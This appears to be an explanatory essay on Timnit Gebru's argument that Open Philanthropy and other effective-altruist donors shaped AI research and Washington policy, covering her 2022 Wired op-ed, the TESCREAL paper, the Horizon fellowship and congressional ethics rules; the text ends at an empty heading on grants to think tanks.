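# Timnit Gebru on Open Philanthropy's money and AI policy in Washington

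## Gebru, Open Philanthropy and the 2022 Wired op-ed

Timnit Gebru is a computer scientist who studies the social effects of artificial intelligence. She argues that a few very rich donors have pulled AI research toward a speculative catastrophe and away from the damage AI systems do now. Many of these donors have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. Since 2023 the dispute has also concerned government, because some of the money reached congressional offices and think tanks in Washington. That later dispute centres on Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that mainly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

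Gebru, an Eritrean born in Ethiopia, earned her doctorate at Stanford and worked at Apple, Microsoft Research and Google. She became known for her work on bias. In 2018 she and Joy Buolamwini showed that commercial face-analysis programs misjudged the sex of dark-skinned women far more often than that of light-skinned men. At Google she led the AI ethics team with Margaret Mitchell. The two wrote a paper with others on the dangers of large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict likely sequences of words. Google's managers objected to the paper. Gebru says Google fired her over it in December 2020; Google said she had resigned. A year later she founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which works outside the technology companies.

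### Effective altruism and Open Philanthropy

Effective altruists give to many causes, including malaria prevention, but part of the movement gives priority to existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. With about eight billion people alive, an act that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 lives on average, and vastly more if future generations are counted. By this reasoning, a small chance of disaster from artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do most of the intellectual work that people do, can outweigh a harm that is certain and visible. The weak point is that nobody can observe how much an act lowers the risk, and a donor who guesses a thousand times too high overrates the cause a thousandfold.

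Gebru, by contrast, starts with the harms AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, exploited labour, surveillance and unlicensed use of people's work.

The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that Open Philanthropy supports the effective altruism community directly, alongside global health, animal rights and AI safety. Moskovitz and Tuna supply most of the money, and their foundation, Good Ventures, has no employees. According to Open Philanthropy's *Governance*, a web page from before the organisation changed its name, its staff research causes and recommend grants, which Good Ventures and several other entities then pay. The couple also cover the running costs.

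So the staff make most of the funding decisions, but the donors are still involved. Tuna chaired both of Open Philanthropy's boards and Moskovitz sat on both. In 2024 Good Ventures decided to stop funding a handful of smaller causes, which made up less than 5 per cent of its annual giving, and Open Philanthropy apologised to the grantees for the surprise.

Coefficient Giving (2025) explained that staff compare causes by how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply, how little philanthropic money it already attracts, and how much progress more money could buy. They can measure the results of work on lead poisoning in people's blood, but they can't measure a reduction in the probability of a catastrophe that way, so there they rely more on qualitative comparison and ranking. Their decisions therefore depend a good deal on trust. Tuna said in Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection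 Point* that for most of her time in philanthropy her heart was in global health. When Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety in 2015, she did not at first feel the urgency her colleagues felt. Watching AI progress, and trusting the people closest to it, changed her mind.

The couple have given away more than $5 billion. On 18 November 2025 Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving to mark a shift toward serving other donors as well. Those donors' contributions passed $100 million in 2024 and $200 million in 2025. Tuna still chairs both boards, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure*.

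### The op-ed

Gebru's Wired op-ed, *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, came out on 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT. Sam Bankman-Fried, one of effective altruism's largest funders, had seen his cryptocurrency exchange FTX go bankrupt that month, and journalists were busy covering the collapse. Gebru complained that they had written much less about what the movement was doing to AI research.

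She names seven donors: Elon Musk; Vitalik Buterin and Ben Delo, who made their fortunes in cryptocurrency; Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype; the investor Peter Thiel; Moskovitz; and Bankman-Fried. She therefore named Moskovitz from the start, but she does not mention Open Philanthropy, Tuna or Congress, and she mentions think tanks only in passing.

According to Gebru, effective altruists believe that AGI is probably inevitable and might exterminate humanity, and they conclude that someone well-meaning should build a good one. She likens this to creating a benevolent god rather than a devil. A donor who thinks this way can fund the development of powerful AI and regard the funding as safety work.

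OpenAI is Gebru's main example. Musk, Thiel and others started it in 2015 with a pledge of $1 billion and a mission to make AGI benefit all of humanity. Five years later it released GPT-3, a large language model, which in Gebru's account set off a race to build larger and larger ones. She warned about that race in the paper that led to her departure from Google. By late 2022 she could point to results of the race. Meta had released Galactica, a model for summarising papers and writing scientific text. It withdrew the public demonstration after three days because researchers had got the model to produce articles on subjects such as the benefits of eating crushed glass. The race also extended to image generators. OpenAI had restricted the sharing of realistic generated faces on social media, but start-ups such as Stability AI called such precautions paternalistic, and OpenAI dropped the restriction.

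Other channels reach researchers directly, often while they are young. 80,000 Hours, the movement's career-advice service, put technical AI safety research and AI governance at the top of its recommended careers. Grants paid for recruiting at major universities, and student chapters wrote AI safety courses and taught them at places like Stanford. The FTX Future Fund, Bankman-Fried's charity, sponsored a safety workshop with $100,000 in prizes at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. Gebru concludes that researchers follow the funding, and that the field therefore promises a splendid future while its products hurt marginalised groups now.

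The underlying disagreement is about who should get to decide. Tuna sees one advantage of philanthropy in donors' freedom to back things that look speculative without having to justify each decision to voters or shareholders, as governments and companies do. Gebru objects to that freedom. In her view, people with money and influence set the direction of a technology, which is not inevitable, and the people it harms have no say.

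Her one example of an alternative is Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand that built language technology to help revive te reo Māori. It based its data licence on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, so that data taken from Māori people benefits them first. She contrasts this with Stability AI, which scraped artists' work without consent or credit. The example makes clear what she means by technology that serves people: the community that supplies the data also controls it and gains from it. It is less helpful on the funding problem that fills the rest of the piece, because Gebru does not say who would pay for a hundred such projects, or what would keep a rich donor from outspending them.

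### The figures

The biggest claim about effective altruist money concerns Anthropic, a company that former OpenAI staff founded to do AI safety research. Gebru writes that it had raised $704 million, most of it from effective altruist billionaires like Tallinn, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried. The total is right. Anthropic (2021) announced a first round of $124 million, which Tallinn led and Moskovitz joined, and Anthropic followed it with a second round of $580 million, which Bankman-Fried led. (Gebru puts the whole sum in 2021, but the second round came in April 2022.)

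"Most" is also right, though nearly all of the money came from Bankman-Fried. He invested roughly $500 million, according to Blockworks' *FTX can sell its Anthropic stake, judge rules*, which is about 71 per cent of the total. Anthropic named Moskovitz only among the investors in the smaller round and did not publish his share. All of this money was investment rather than charity. A judge later let FTX's bankrupt estate sell its 8 per cent stake, which Blockworks expected to bring in more than $1 billion. Gebru does not distinguish gifts from investments, which may be fair for her purpose, since both pay for building models. But readers of the op-ed cannot tell how much of the influence she describes came from charity.

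Gebru got the prizes wrong. *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022*, the workshop's call for papers, offered $50,000 for best papers, half of what she reported, and another $50,000 to researchers who explained how their work related to existential risk. I doubt the correction would trouble her, since the second $50,000 paid researchers to engage with the arguments she accuses donors of pushing into the field.

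The team at the sponsor, the Future Fund, resigned when FTX collapsed. The fund had also been running another contest, with prizes of up to $1.5 million for work on the future of AI. In *Announcing the Future Fund’s AI Worldview Prize*, Nick Beckstead told entrants to that contest that the prizes would very probably never be paid, and pointed them to a similar contest at Open Philanthropy.

Her claim about Stanford has some support. A graduate named Gabriel Mukobi had organised a campus AI safety group there, according to *Washington Post article about EA university groups*, a summary of later press coverage. The same coverage mentioned a freshman course on human extinction, but two professors, not a student chapter, taught it.

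Gebru's evidence is weakest on whether OpenAI was an effective altruist project, which is the point her argument most depends on if OpenAI started the race. To connect Thiel and Musk to the movement, she cites talks at its conferences in 2013 and 2015, but speaking at a conference doesn't make someone a member. She also cites Musk's remark that longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in today's choices, is a close match for his philosophy. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI would have been stronger evidence, but she does not mention it. Her worst examples of carelessness come from Meta and Stability AI, and she ties neither company to the movement.

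### The replies

None of these points came up when a member reposted the op-ed on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. The thread is short and rather cross. The member who posted it treated the op-ed as misinformation and proposed a database of similar articles. Another member thought the database would be a waste of time and dismissed such articles as bad-faith attacks that careful people would see through. Neither identified a false statement in the op-ed.

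A third commenter did engage with her argument, writing that Gebru had made a good case elsewhere that existing AI systems harm marginalised communities, but that in the op-ed she blamed those harms on effective altruism, in the mistaken belief that investors' financial interests had captured safety research. The commenter thought the best answer would be to work on the problems she raises, including AI's carbon footprint, propaganda, the exploitation of data workers and the concentration of power. The reply is generous but slightly misreads her. The op-ed is about an ideology with billionaire adherents, and her objection would stand even if none of them profited.

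The commenter's complaint leads to one that is harder to answer, which is that Gebru blames the people who warn about advanced AI for the race to build it. Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued for many years that advanced AI could kill everyone, but he built neither GPT-3 nor Galactica. It would be unjust to hold him responsible for them just because he shares a worry with OpenAI's founders. Gebru invites this complaint by habitually writing about "EAs" as a single group.

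The objection is much weaker against the laboratories and their backers, because the people warning about AI there were also building it. Anthropic raised its second round to pay for large-scale experimental infrastructure. Career advice also encouraged people to work at the laboratories. In a Forum thread about a later talk by Gebru, titled *Two important recent AI talks*, one member said it was incorrect that AI safety advocates encourage work at AGI companies. Another replied that the 80,000 Hours job board was then encouraging people to work at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. The first conceded the point and explained that they had been thinking of Yudkowsky.

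That critic found Gebru somewhat naive about existential risk but agreed with her that hype about AGI encourages a race. The argument is that users can easily switch between language models, so a lead in today's market gives a company little lasting advantage, and competing for it is ordinary business. Talk of an arms race makes sense only if people expect some future system to give its owner a decisive advantage, and that expectation comes largely from speculation about AGI. On this view, even a sincere warning that AGI could end the world can work as an advertisement, because it implies that AGI will be powerful.

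Not everyone who warned about advanced AI was asking anyone to stop building it. Katja Grace, a researcher worried about advanced AI, wrote in AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* that her part of the AI safety community had shown notably little interest in slowing the technology down, and that she thought this was a mistake. One reason she had encountered, from the blogger Scott Alexander, was that restraint would mainly hold back the United States and let others get ahead. Grace spoke only for the part of the community she knew, but her account fits Gebru's description of people who feared AGI and more or less took its arrival for granted. It does not settle whether Google and Meta would have built much the same models without OpenAI, which neither Gebru nor the commenters on the Forum discussed.

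## Gebru's argument about donors and policy since 2023

The op-ed was about who paid for AI research. By the summer of 2023 Gebru was making a similar argument about government. That October Politico reported, in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, that Open Philanthropy was paying for AI fellows in Congress and research at think tanks. Gebru's criticism is similar to the article's, but the findings are Politico's. The article's warnings about distraction came from two other computer scientists, Deborah Raji of Berkeley and Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University.

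Gebru has named Moskovitz and Open Philanthropy as funders of AI companies and safety groups, but her fullest statement about government concerns billionaires and AI companies in general. She made the statement at an online event with the philosopher Émile P. Torres in the summer of 2023, before Politico's report. In Truthdig's transcript, *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, she discussed Musk, Thiel and Bankman-Fried, OpenAI's appeal to Congress for regulation, and effective altruist money at Stanford, but did not mention Moskovitz or Open Philanthropy.

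In January 2024, Gebru talked on Paris Marx's podcast, Tech Won't Save Us, about how AI companies had shaped regulation. The show notes for the episode, *AI Hype Distracted Us From Real Problems*, link to Politico's reporting on who influences AI policy in the United States and Britain. The notes don't include that reporting in their list of things Gebru brought up, so the link may well have been Marx's idea. Marx interviewed her again about AI's new role in geopolitics in *AI Hype Enters Its Geopolitics Era* (2025).

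### The argument

Gebru's statements add up to an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. The rich donors behind AI believe that an almost all-powerful machine is coming, and that it will bring either paradise or extinction.
2. They fund the people who advise governments about AI.
3. Governments therefore attend to the imagined machine instead of the products that companies sell now.
4. So companies escape liability under laws that already exist.

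Gebru has developed the first premise furthest. She treats the promise of paradise and the fear of extinction as a single belief, because in both cases a small group of insiders has to control the AI. Her main example is Musk. After Google bought the AI company DeepMind in 2014, he warned of disaster and helped to start OpenAI. When OpenAI grew close to Microsoft, he signed an open letter asking for a pause in advanced AI research, and then started a competitor, xAI. Gebru said he announced xAI the next day. According to Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, a digest of her later paper with Torres, the gap was three months, so her timing was wrong, but the pattern she describes still holds.

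Gebru also argues that rich people like the belief because it lets them think they are important and clever and should be saving humanity. It doesn't require them to give money to people who are poor now or to treat their workers better. Compared with saving humanity, a racial discrimination case at a billionaire's factory (her example, again from Musk) looks like a small concern.

She offers much less evidence for the second premise. At the 2023 event she recommended an article about effective altruist money at Stanford, but her most striking example of influence involved no money. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, had not belonged to these circles. By her account, he became convinced of the danger after talking to Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that warns about advanced AI. Gebru wondered whether scientists take up the idea because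 they want to feel important. If she is right about Bengio, a conversation changed his mind, and his opinion probably matters more to a senator than that of a junior aide whose salary a donor pays.

Gebru supports the third premise with public statements by AI companies and scientists. OpenAI told Congress that it was scared and that AI needed regulation, then said it might have to leave the European Union when the EU moved to regulate AI. Gebru recalled Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, telling CNN that her worries about language models were minuscule compared with his. Gebru thinks this kind of talk makes officials forget that AI companies are companies. In her view, taking artists' work without consent and exploiting the workers who filter a chatbot's output are ordinary corporate misconduct, which existing agencies already have jurisdiction over.

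This premise depends heavily on the word "imagined," which expresses a judgement about the technology. That judgement could turn out to be wrong even if Gebru is right about every donor, and it has become harder to defend as models have improved since 2023.

At the event, Gebru didn't give enough support for the last step of her argument. An agency can enforce discrimination or wage law while Congress holds hearings about superintelligence. Her conclusion follows only if talk of powerful future machines weakens the enforcement of current law. Gebru and Torres later suggested how that might happen.

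### What the TESCREAL paper adds

They published their suggestion in a paper in the journal First Monday in April 2024. TESCREAL is their acronym for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to improve on the human body and mind, and extropians were an early libertarian branch of transhumanism. Singularitarians expect self-improving AI to overtake humanity. Cosmists hope to spread through space and remake it, and rationalists train themselves to reason without bias. Torres, a former longtermist, said at the 2023 event that they had needed a single word because the same people kept appearing in several of these movements.

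The suggestion about enforcement is that when people describe a program as thinking or sentient, they start to blame it for what it does and forget the company that built it. Similarly, as Jaiswal (2025) summarises the argument in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a company that presents its pursuit of AGI as a safety project can call itself a safety organisation while it makes unsafe products and gathers power. Talk about the future could plausibly protect a company now in these ways, but confirming this would require evidence that regulators or courts went easier on a company because of such talk.

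The paper also records payments, and here Gebru does name Open Philanthropy. Globaia lists its $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017, which the op-ed had left out, and $5.16 million for the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with extinction risk. Moskovitz and Buterin are listed among the top contributors to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded. The paper's table of affiliations, as reproduced by Globaia, lists Moskovitz as funding effective altruism through Open Philanthropy.

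The grant to the Center for AI Safety is weaker evidence than the one to OpenAI. Gebru and Torres connect it to Musk's xAI because the center's director advises the company, and Globaia even lists xAI as the recipient. But the center received the money, and its director's advisory role does not make it a grant to Musk. All the payments on the list went to companies and research or advocacy groups, and none paid for a post in government.

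Much of the paper is about eugenics, which Gebru said was the part that interested her most. Gebru and Torres connect the movements to eugenics through transhumanism, a word popularised in 1957 by Julian Huxley, who later became president of the British Eugenics Society. They see the same tradition in the movements' preoccupation with IQ. The argument about donors would be equally strong without this history, which cannot explain why Open Philanthropy made a particular grant.

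Since the op-ed, Gebru has argued more clearly that developers should build tools for specific tasks instead. Engineers can test a program that detects a crop disease because they know what it is supposed to do, but nobody can write a complete test for a machine that is supposed to do everything. Such a machine can also draw money away from better tools. The technology chief of Lesan AI, a start-up that translates Ethiopian languages, reported that investors walked away because they thought OpenAI and Meta had made the company obsolete, although the big models performed poorly in those languages.

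Ozy Brennan replied to the paper in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an article in Asterisk magazine, and asked whether the label is informative. It may be useful for the history of an idea, but I think it is of little use for policy because it covers people who want opposite laws. Gebru and Torres count both Tallinn and the investor Marc Andreessen among the billionaires in or near these movements. Some people under the label want strict rules on advanced AI, while those who call themselves effective accelerationists say that any slowdown will cost lives. Torres answers that the two camps want the same future and differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone, but that difference decides what a donor asks Congress to do.

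### The gift to the Future of Life Institute

DAIR's web page about the paper, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, listed further reading, including a Politico article under the heading "The Future of Life's $665 million TESCREAL donation". The page offered no comment beyond the heading and the article's opening sentence. Gebru's institute probably included the article because the donor was Buterin, whom the paper counts among the movements' billionaires, and the recipient lobbies governments about AI. The donation is a much clearer example of the second premise than anything Gebru said in 2023. However, the money was not Open Philanthropy's, and the page did not link to Politico's earlier report about Open Philanthropy's money. A later version of the page does not link to the article about the $665 million donation.

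*The little-known AI group that got $660 million* (Bordelon, 2024) describes how the institute got rich. It had $2.4 million at the start of 2021. That May, Buterin gave it a large amount of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency that someone had apparently given him only days before. The gift was ultimately worth $665.8 million, and the institute disclosed it in a little-noticed European transparency filing in 2023. The institute had about two dozen employees, but its funds were now on the scale of the Brookings Institution's.

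The institute wanted governments to require licences to develop advanced AI. Its lobbyists helped to get rules on general-purpose models into the EU's AI Act, and four groups it had funded were advising the US government's new AI Safety Institute. Buterin seems to share the fear behind this work. In November 2023 he wrote that AI could conceivably "end humanity for good".

So far the case fits Gebru's argument well, but the institute has spent little on lobbying Congress. It spent $180,000 in 2023, less than 0.03 per cent of the gift, and its spokesman, Ben Cumming, put its legal limit at $1 million a year. It could spend more by making grants to other groups, but in March 2024 a donor-advised fund and asset managers held most of the money. The institute had barely begun to use the gift, which was large enough to let it influence policy for decades.

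The argument's conclusion fits less well, because the Future of Life Institute was asking for stricter law than some large companies wanted. Cumming said that the institute's efforts were small beside Big Tech's campaign against regulation, and Bordelon named Meta and IBM among the companies opposing strict rules. The institute's *Finances* also states that it refuses donations from Big Tech and describes Buterin's gift as unconditional. Melanie Mitchell, a researcher at the Santa Fe Institute (not the Margaret Mitchell who worked with Gebru at Google), told Bordelon that licences could still help the leading AI companies by making it harder for start-ups to compete. Even if Mitchell is right, this does not establish Gebru's conclusion, because a company that gains from a licensing law is still subject to it.

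### How the argument has changed

| | Wired op-ed, 2022 | Statements since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the money reaches | AI companies, researchers and students | Also groups that lobby or advise governments |
| What it changes | What people build and study | Also which dangers officials worry about, and who answers for harm |
| Evidence | Investments, prizes, career advice, student courses | Also named grants, a history of the ideas, and companies' dealings with legislators |
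| Remedy | Projects that communities control | Also enforcement of existing law, consent for data, fair treatment of workers, and narrow systems |

Most of the new evidence supports the older claim that these donors funded AI development. Gebru has added less evidence of her own for the newer claim about government, so readers have to consult Politico for that.

Gebru's proposed remedies are more specific than before. At the 2023 event, a viewer asked what policies people should support if they distrusted a pause. Gebru wanted companies to open their training data to inspection and prove that they had not stolen it. She also wanted companies to use people's work only if they had opted in, and she wanted to make it harder for companies to exploit the workers who label and filter data. She had already said in March 2022, in Fortune's *Ex-Google AI skeptic Timnit Gebru starts anew* (2022), that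 she wanted legislation from Congress to put the burden of proof on companies.

These rules would also help a small project like Te Hiku Media compete with rich companies. A company that has to ask for data and pay for it loses part of its advantage over a broadcaster that already has its community's consent. Gebru also urged people to invest in small local organisations, but again did not say where the money would come from.

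### Gebru's position in late 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of several technology companies signed voluntary AI safety standards at the White House. Two days later, Goodman (2026) published an interview with Gebru, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*. "What is actually happening is regulatory capture," she said, meaning that an industry shapes the rules on itself to its own advantage. She accused Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei of marketing faulty, unreliable systems as superintelligent, and of lobbying to police themselves to avoid liability under existing laws.

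Gebru's argument reaches the same conclusion as in 2023, but the heads of the companies now spread the fear themselves, and effective altruist donors play a smaller part. This makes her case simpler, because she no longer has to trace money from a donor through an adviser to a law. The White House standards are also better evidence for her than a licensing law would be, since a company that breaks a voluntary promise commits no offence. However, the standards don't repeal any law. A company that signs them is as liable for discrimination as it was before, unless officials treat the promise as a substitute for enforcement.

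Gebru discussed the donors again a month later, after finishing a book, *Deep Unlearning*, when Duran (2026) interviewed her in *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*. She said that the people pouring money into AI had talked about their fear of it ever since they got involved, and she named Musk, Thiel and Tallinn, "or any of these billionaires you want to mention". She did not name Moskovitz, though he would also fit the description. Duran added that early money for a fringe group in Berkeley had gone on to shape the story the world hears about AI.

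All three men backed DeepMind early, so she is right that they funded the technology. Tallinn matches her description best. He donates to the Future of Life Institute and sits on its board. According to Bordelon, he said on a podcast in November 2023 that safety research would not be ready in time and that he would now focus on regulation, perhaps by hiring lobbyists. Musk paid for the institute's first research grants. Gebru recalled that when she asked him in 2015 why he worried more about AI than climate change, he answered that climate change would not kill every single human. The evidence on Thiel is older and consists mostly of his early funding of Yudkowsky's institute, DeepMind and OpenAI.

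Gebru cares less about whether such people are sincere than about what they gain. She told Duran that OpenAI and Anthropic had been playing up the danger as they prepared to sell shares to the public and sought defence contracts, then said they were also using it as an excuse not to sell shares. Either claim may be true, but a motive that explains both selling shares and not selling them would have explained whatever the companies did.

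## The grants, fellows and think tanks, and the dispute over their independence

Gebru's second premise, that rich donors pay the people who advise governments about AI, is better supported by journalism than by her own statements. In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Politico, 13 October 2023), Brendan Bordelon found that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, and had given the think tanks tens of millions of dollars in direct grants. The organisations did not dispute the payments, but said the money had not compromised anyone's independence.

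### From the grant to the Senate office

The fellowship grew out of a hiring problem. In 2019 Remco Zwetsloot, a political scientist who had spent a few months as an OpenAI contractor, was helping to staff Georgetown University's new Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). He kept meeting people who understood AI but had never worked in policy, which made them risky to hire. Open Philanthropy, CSET's main funder, agreed to incubate a training programme. Zwetsloot said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that it did so because he had never run a nonprofit and had no legal entity of his own. In 2022 Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows. Zwetsloot then moved the programme into a separate nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service.

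A Horizon fellow starts with about ten weeks of part-time training, mostly online, in how Washington works and how to write for policymakers. The fellow then talks to offices that might want a specialist. If the fellow and an office suit each other, Horizon, not the office, pays the fellow to work there full time for a year or two. In 2023 most fellows earned $105,000 a year plus money for health insurance, and junior fellows, mostly recent graduates, earned $70,000. A later recruiting notice at Rutgers listed a range of $78,000 to more than $190,000.

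One fellow took this route from a job at OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley had recently proposed requiring companies to have a licence to work on advanced AI. It is not publicly known whether the fellow was helping with that plan. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not tell Politico, and said that the senator made his own decisions.

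Other fellows worked for Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading on AI legislation for the majority leader, Chuck Schumer. Current and former fellows also worked for the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee and the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State. Open Philanthropy's website listed "drafting legislation" among a fellow's tasks. Photographs of a closed Senate forum on AI show the fellows from Heinrich's and Rounds's offices in the room.

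The offices described more modest roles. A spokesperson said Heinrich's fellow always worked under senior staff. Young's fellow specialised in biosecurity and had little to do with AI policy. The Commerce Committee's fellow had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, and the committee had since hired that person full-time. Bordelon showed that fellows were well placed to shape AI bills but did not identify any provision they had written.

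### The rules for outside fellows

Politico wrote that the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits like Horizon pay fellows on Capitol Hill or in the federal government. The Act lets certain nonprofits lend an employee to a "Federal agency" for up to two years, and the head of the agency can add two more. But govinfo's *Government Organization and Employees* defines an agency to include executive agencies, military departments, the courts and a list of bodies such as the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office. The list does not include the House, the Senate or members' offices. The government's personnel office may add "similar agencies" of the legislative branch, but a senator's staff has little in common with a listed body such as the Botanic Garden.

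Politico was right about the Defense Department and apparently wrong about Congress. Lazzaro (2023) repeated the statement within days in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. The Washington Examiner repeated it in late 2025 in *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

The error matters because Congress has its own rules on conflicts of interest. Neither chamber lets private donors subsidise official work, but both make a conditional exception for fellowships that mainly educate the fellow. The Senate Ethics Committee's *Prohibition of Unofficial Office Accounts* bars a fellow whose pay comes primarily from a single company, individual or industry from working on issues related to that funder's interests. The House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022) says an office should not give a fellow duties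 that benefit the sponsor, even indirectly. For example, a scientist on a drug company's payroll may join the Science Committee if she does not work on legislation that would directly benefit the company.

Tim Stretton, who directs congressional oversight work at the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), told Politico that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has specific policy interests. He called Horizon's arrangement "a conflict of interest". By his standard, a Horizon fellow in a Senate office could hardly work on AI. The Senate's guidance refers to a funder's "interest" without specifying whether that means money or opinions. If it means only money, the case against Horizon depends on Open Philanthropy's ties to AI companies. If it also includes opinions, the guidance would apply to many fellowships, because organisations tend to sponsor fellows in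 subjects they care about.

POGO had already found cases well outside AI. Its *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows* describes a fellow who received $60,000 from the American Nuclear Society in a year when he worked on an energy bill that the society publicly endorsed. POGO also sends fellows to Congress. It bars them from work that would benefit POGO, publishes their stipends and talks with them only about employment matters. At least on Stretton's reading, the first rule would be much harder for Horizon to adopt, because Horizon exists to supply AI specialists and its largest known funder has strong views about AI.

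David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, objected mainly to paying fellows through an intermediary, Horizon. He told Politico that this suggested an attempt to mask the fellows' ties to Open Philanthropy, effective altruism or the AI companies, and he wanted full disclosure. Lazzaro went further and called the influence covert, which is too strong, because Horizon's website showed where fellows worked and Open Philanthropy described the fellowship on its own.

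The official disclosure forms would not have helped much, though. A senator must report who pays an outside fellow and how much, but the form need only name the immediate source. POGO described four fellows whose forms correctly named a nonprofit institute but left out its corporate backers, including Coca-Cola and the American Petroleum Institute. A form that named only Horizon would also comply. About 14 per cent of the 442 reports the Senate received between April 2016 and July 2018 gave no source at all. The House did not require such reports.

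### Ties to OpenAI and Anthropic

The financial version of the charge is easier to check. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, said the $30 million it gave OpenAI in 2017 paid for safety work and bought no shares. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's co-founder and former head, sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, according to Fortune (2025). Sam Altman also led a $50 million investment in Asana, Moskovitz's software company, in 2016. In October 2023, Adam D'Angelo sat on the boards of both Asana and OpenAI.

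These ties to OpenAI have weakened. The grant is nine years old, Karnofsky's term on the board ended in 2021, and Moskovitz fell out with OpenAI's leaders as the company became more of a business, according to a New York Times article quoted by Jacobine (2026) in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*.

The ties to Anthropic were closer. When Politico published its article, Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants on AI policy, was one of Anthropic's four directors. Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, had just become one of five trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects company directors. Levine said that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in the company, and RAND called Matheny a "financially disinterested trustee". Both men held those seats in 2023 and may not hold them now. Karnofsky was married to Anthropic's president,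 Daniela Amodei, and had once been the roommate of her brother Dario, the chief executive. Fortune reported in February 2025 that Anthropic had since hired Karnofsky.

Moskovitz himself owned part of Anthropic. He told Politico he had invested to promote safety and would put any returns into philanthropy. In 2025 he moved the stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, and Pollard's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) put its valuation at a record $1.5 trillion. The New York Times expected the early investment to be worth billions.

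Levine had told Politico that it was "misguided" to think that the funders or their grantees were after money. The transfer is good evidence for his view, since people who want to get rich do not usually give away half a billion dollars. But it came two years after the article, so Moskovitz still owned the shares while the first fellows were at work. It also moved the financial interest to a charity rather than ending it, because a charity that holds Anthropic shares has more to give away when Anthropic does well. However, Moskovitz has worried publicly that Anthropic and AI in general are advancing too fast for society to control, and an investor who mainly wanted the share price to rise would be unlikely to say that.

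### Screening and donors at Horizon

Zwetsloot replies that Horizon has no policy agenda to pass on. He told Politico that it does not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or direct fellows to particular offices. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that it turns down donors who appear to want specific policy outcomes, and that some former employees of AI companies are quite critical of those companies. Levine added that Open Philanthropy took no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows, even while it was incubating the programme.

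Bordelon found a document that casts doubt on this account. Open Philanthropy's description of the fellowship, last updated in August 2022, said it would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". It also promised ideological diversity and said applicants were not expected to hold any particular worldview. A programme can welcome people with one set of concerns without rejecting others, so the document does not prove that Zwetsloot was wrong about screening, but such an invitation affects who applies. Horizon's page about the fellowship no longer contained the wording by the time Bordelon wrote.

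Horizon's recruiting still reaches effective altruists directly. A page on the movement's main website, *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, lists the programme under global catastrophic risks. Recruiting also reaches people outside the movement, through pages such as Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). A source close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that fellows hold a wide range of views, and some have published essays against apocalyptic arguments and heavy regulation. The source's impressions came from socialising with fellows, so a proper survey of their opinions would be better evidence than either side's assurances.

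The claim of financial independence is weaker. Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked what share of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. He told The Chronicle that its launch grants gave Horizon some runway and that it now had to raise money from many sources. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which uses tax data, lists four gifts to Horizon in 2023. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, gave $11.8 million, about 99 per cent of the listed total, and the other three gifts add up to $140,000.

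Horizon spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent nonprofit, so the 2023 gift alone could have covered more than four such years. A donor that large can have influence without giving instructions, because Horizon's managers would know they could not afford to lose its money. Nothing published shows that they ever changed a decision for that reason.

### Grants to the think tanks

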